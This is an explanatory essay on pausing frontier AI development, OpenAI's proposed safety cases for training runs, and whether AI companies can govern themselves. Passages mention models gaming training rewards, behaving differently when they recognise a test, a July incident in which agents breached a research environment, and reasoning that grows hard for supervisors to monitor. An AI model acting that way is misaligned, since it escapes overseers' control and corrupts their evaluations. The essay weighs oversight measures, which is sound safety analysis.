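Rivals and computing power affect how much time a slowdown provides. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on what people can do with that time.

Engineers know how to do some of the missing work, such as protecting model weights better, removing a shared service from a test environment, or keeping records of an agent's actions that nobody can alter. Six weeks can be enough for such a job, just as nine months were enough for Uber and Volvo to stop their radars from interfering with each other.

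Other work depends on discoveries. OpenAI warned in its November proposal that a system designed to follow human intentions could still be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports the views of David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities before he resigned. He thinks AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, and that controlling powerful autonomous systems will take "new science".

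Nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. If a necessary discovery has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, an extra six weeks give about a 2.5% chance of getting it, an extra year gives 20%, and two extra years give 36%. Those odds may well justify a two-year delay when the stakes are high, but nobody should call the result safe just because two years have passed.

Waiting could still help without new discoveries, because some existing research tools may work less well on newer models. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned its board that the written reasoning researchers check for errors could become unreadable to human supervisors.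 If each new generation is harder to monitor, researchers will learn more from an extra year with today's models than from a year with their successors.

Amodei is confident that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident or how he would find out he was wrong. This gap is the weakest part of the case for pacing. A company that postpones a model because its safeguards are not ready has a reason to restart when they are, but it also needs to know in advance what result would make it give up.

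### Those who would not slow down

Some people think a slowdown would do more harm than good even if it worked as planned. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's law would have a single point of failure, the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. He also expects big developers with many lawyers to write the rules and keep everyone else out.

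Both dangers are real, but lawmakers can reduce them by requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Appeals take time, which is tolerable when the order delays a new model but much less so when the order is meant to stop an attack in progress. Le Pogam's worry is therefore a reason to design the authority carefully, not to reject it.

Slowing AI could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two could mean that a great many people die who would otherwise have been cured. He accepts this because he thinks the risk of moving too fast is worse. Others, such as Mark Zuckerberg, oppose slowing down. Better safety engineering could reduce the deaths caused by delay, because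 a company can restrict a model's ability to hack while still using it in medicine. But that wouldn't settle how many present deaths are worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

### Safety cases before training continues

A pause needs a rule for ending it, and in August OpenAI had only its own judgement. On 28 September it published a more demanding proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the paper calls "an aspirational north star".

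Researchers had suggested this before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "safety case" in the more traditional sense, for decisions about deployment. OpenAI's emphasis on training makes sense after July, when a model caused damage before anyone had decided to deploy it.

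卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposal in detail. A safety case would have to cover three things:

- alignment, including a search for tasks that reward cheating and for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test
- containment, with several layers of isolation that staff keep trying to break
- monitoring, with a deadline for answering each urgent alert

If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. That pause would not have helped with the June alert, which staff answered but misjudged.

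Another staff member would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. The safety case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous run one time in five. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it one time in 125. But they read the same document, and if it leaves out a shared service that connects the sandboxes, they may all approve the run. The dissent could be the most useful part of the process if its author is allowed to inspect the systems directly rather than rely on the training team's description.

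Finding a new flaw that undermines the safety case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. This avoids a weakness of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reviewers warned that a result for one version may not hold after an update.

By 18 November OpenAI was using safety cases, and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. It admits that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thinks that full implementation would be far ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would help compensate for the rarity of accidents, since attempts are far more common than successful attacks.

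### Can a company govern itself?

The people who would review OpenAI's safety cases all work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board. Khaled Sawaf of the University of Edinburgh thinks that such arrangements are not governance at all. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, compares them to a football team that referees its own match. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governing means judging someone, and a judge's authority can't come from the party being judged.
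2. Companies run their own safety measures, and outside regulators reach an AI system only through the company's reports and cooperation.
3. Cooperation becomes less reliable as threats become more severe, from a harmful answer to one user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems acting without permission.
4. Adequate governance must work across this whole range at once, with no credit for covering part of it.
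5. Therefore no present arrangement is adequate, and whoever judges an AI system must be structurally separate from whoever runs it.

He points out that courts, auditors, bank supervisors and medicines regulators all became independent after self-regulation failed. He proposes an outside "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. It would apply rules written by governments to every request and response in real time, and be accountable to someone other than the company.

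Events in 2026 support part of this. In February, Anthropic removed a rule that might have forced it to stop, without needing anyone else's permission. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. Sawaf wrote in May that no company had paused when an open letter asked for a six-month halt in 2023. OpenAI has since paused and Anthropic has delayed, but both chose when to stop and what would count as success.

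The best reply to Sawaf is that his successful examples are less separate than he suggests. Drug companies run their own clinical trials and send the data to the regulator. Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Banks calculate most of the figures that supervisors examine. These systems depend heavily on cooperation, and work as well as they do because the law punishes lying and lets inspectors look for themselves. The EU already has some of that power over AI models, since it can fine a company that refuses access for an evaluation. Giving regulators similar powers over training would address much of Sawaf's complaint without requiring an outside machine to approve every message.

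Sawaf's own remedy, a layer between an AI system and its users, also fails the standard in his fourth step. It would not have detected the July breach, because the agents were working in OpenAI's research environment and had no users. Sawaf accepts that models in isolated environments fall outside his design. A more reasonable standard would give credit for partial protection, as engineers do when they install a second cooling pump that can't survive every flood. By that standard, a company's internal controls also deserve some credit.

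His remaining argument is a good reason to let outsiders in. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors will get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if the models did so.

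OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. thezvi considers the assessors an excellent choice, but thinks these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The agreements are also voluntary, and a right to inspect and publish is weaker than a right to stop a training run.
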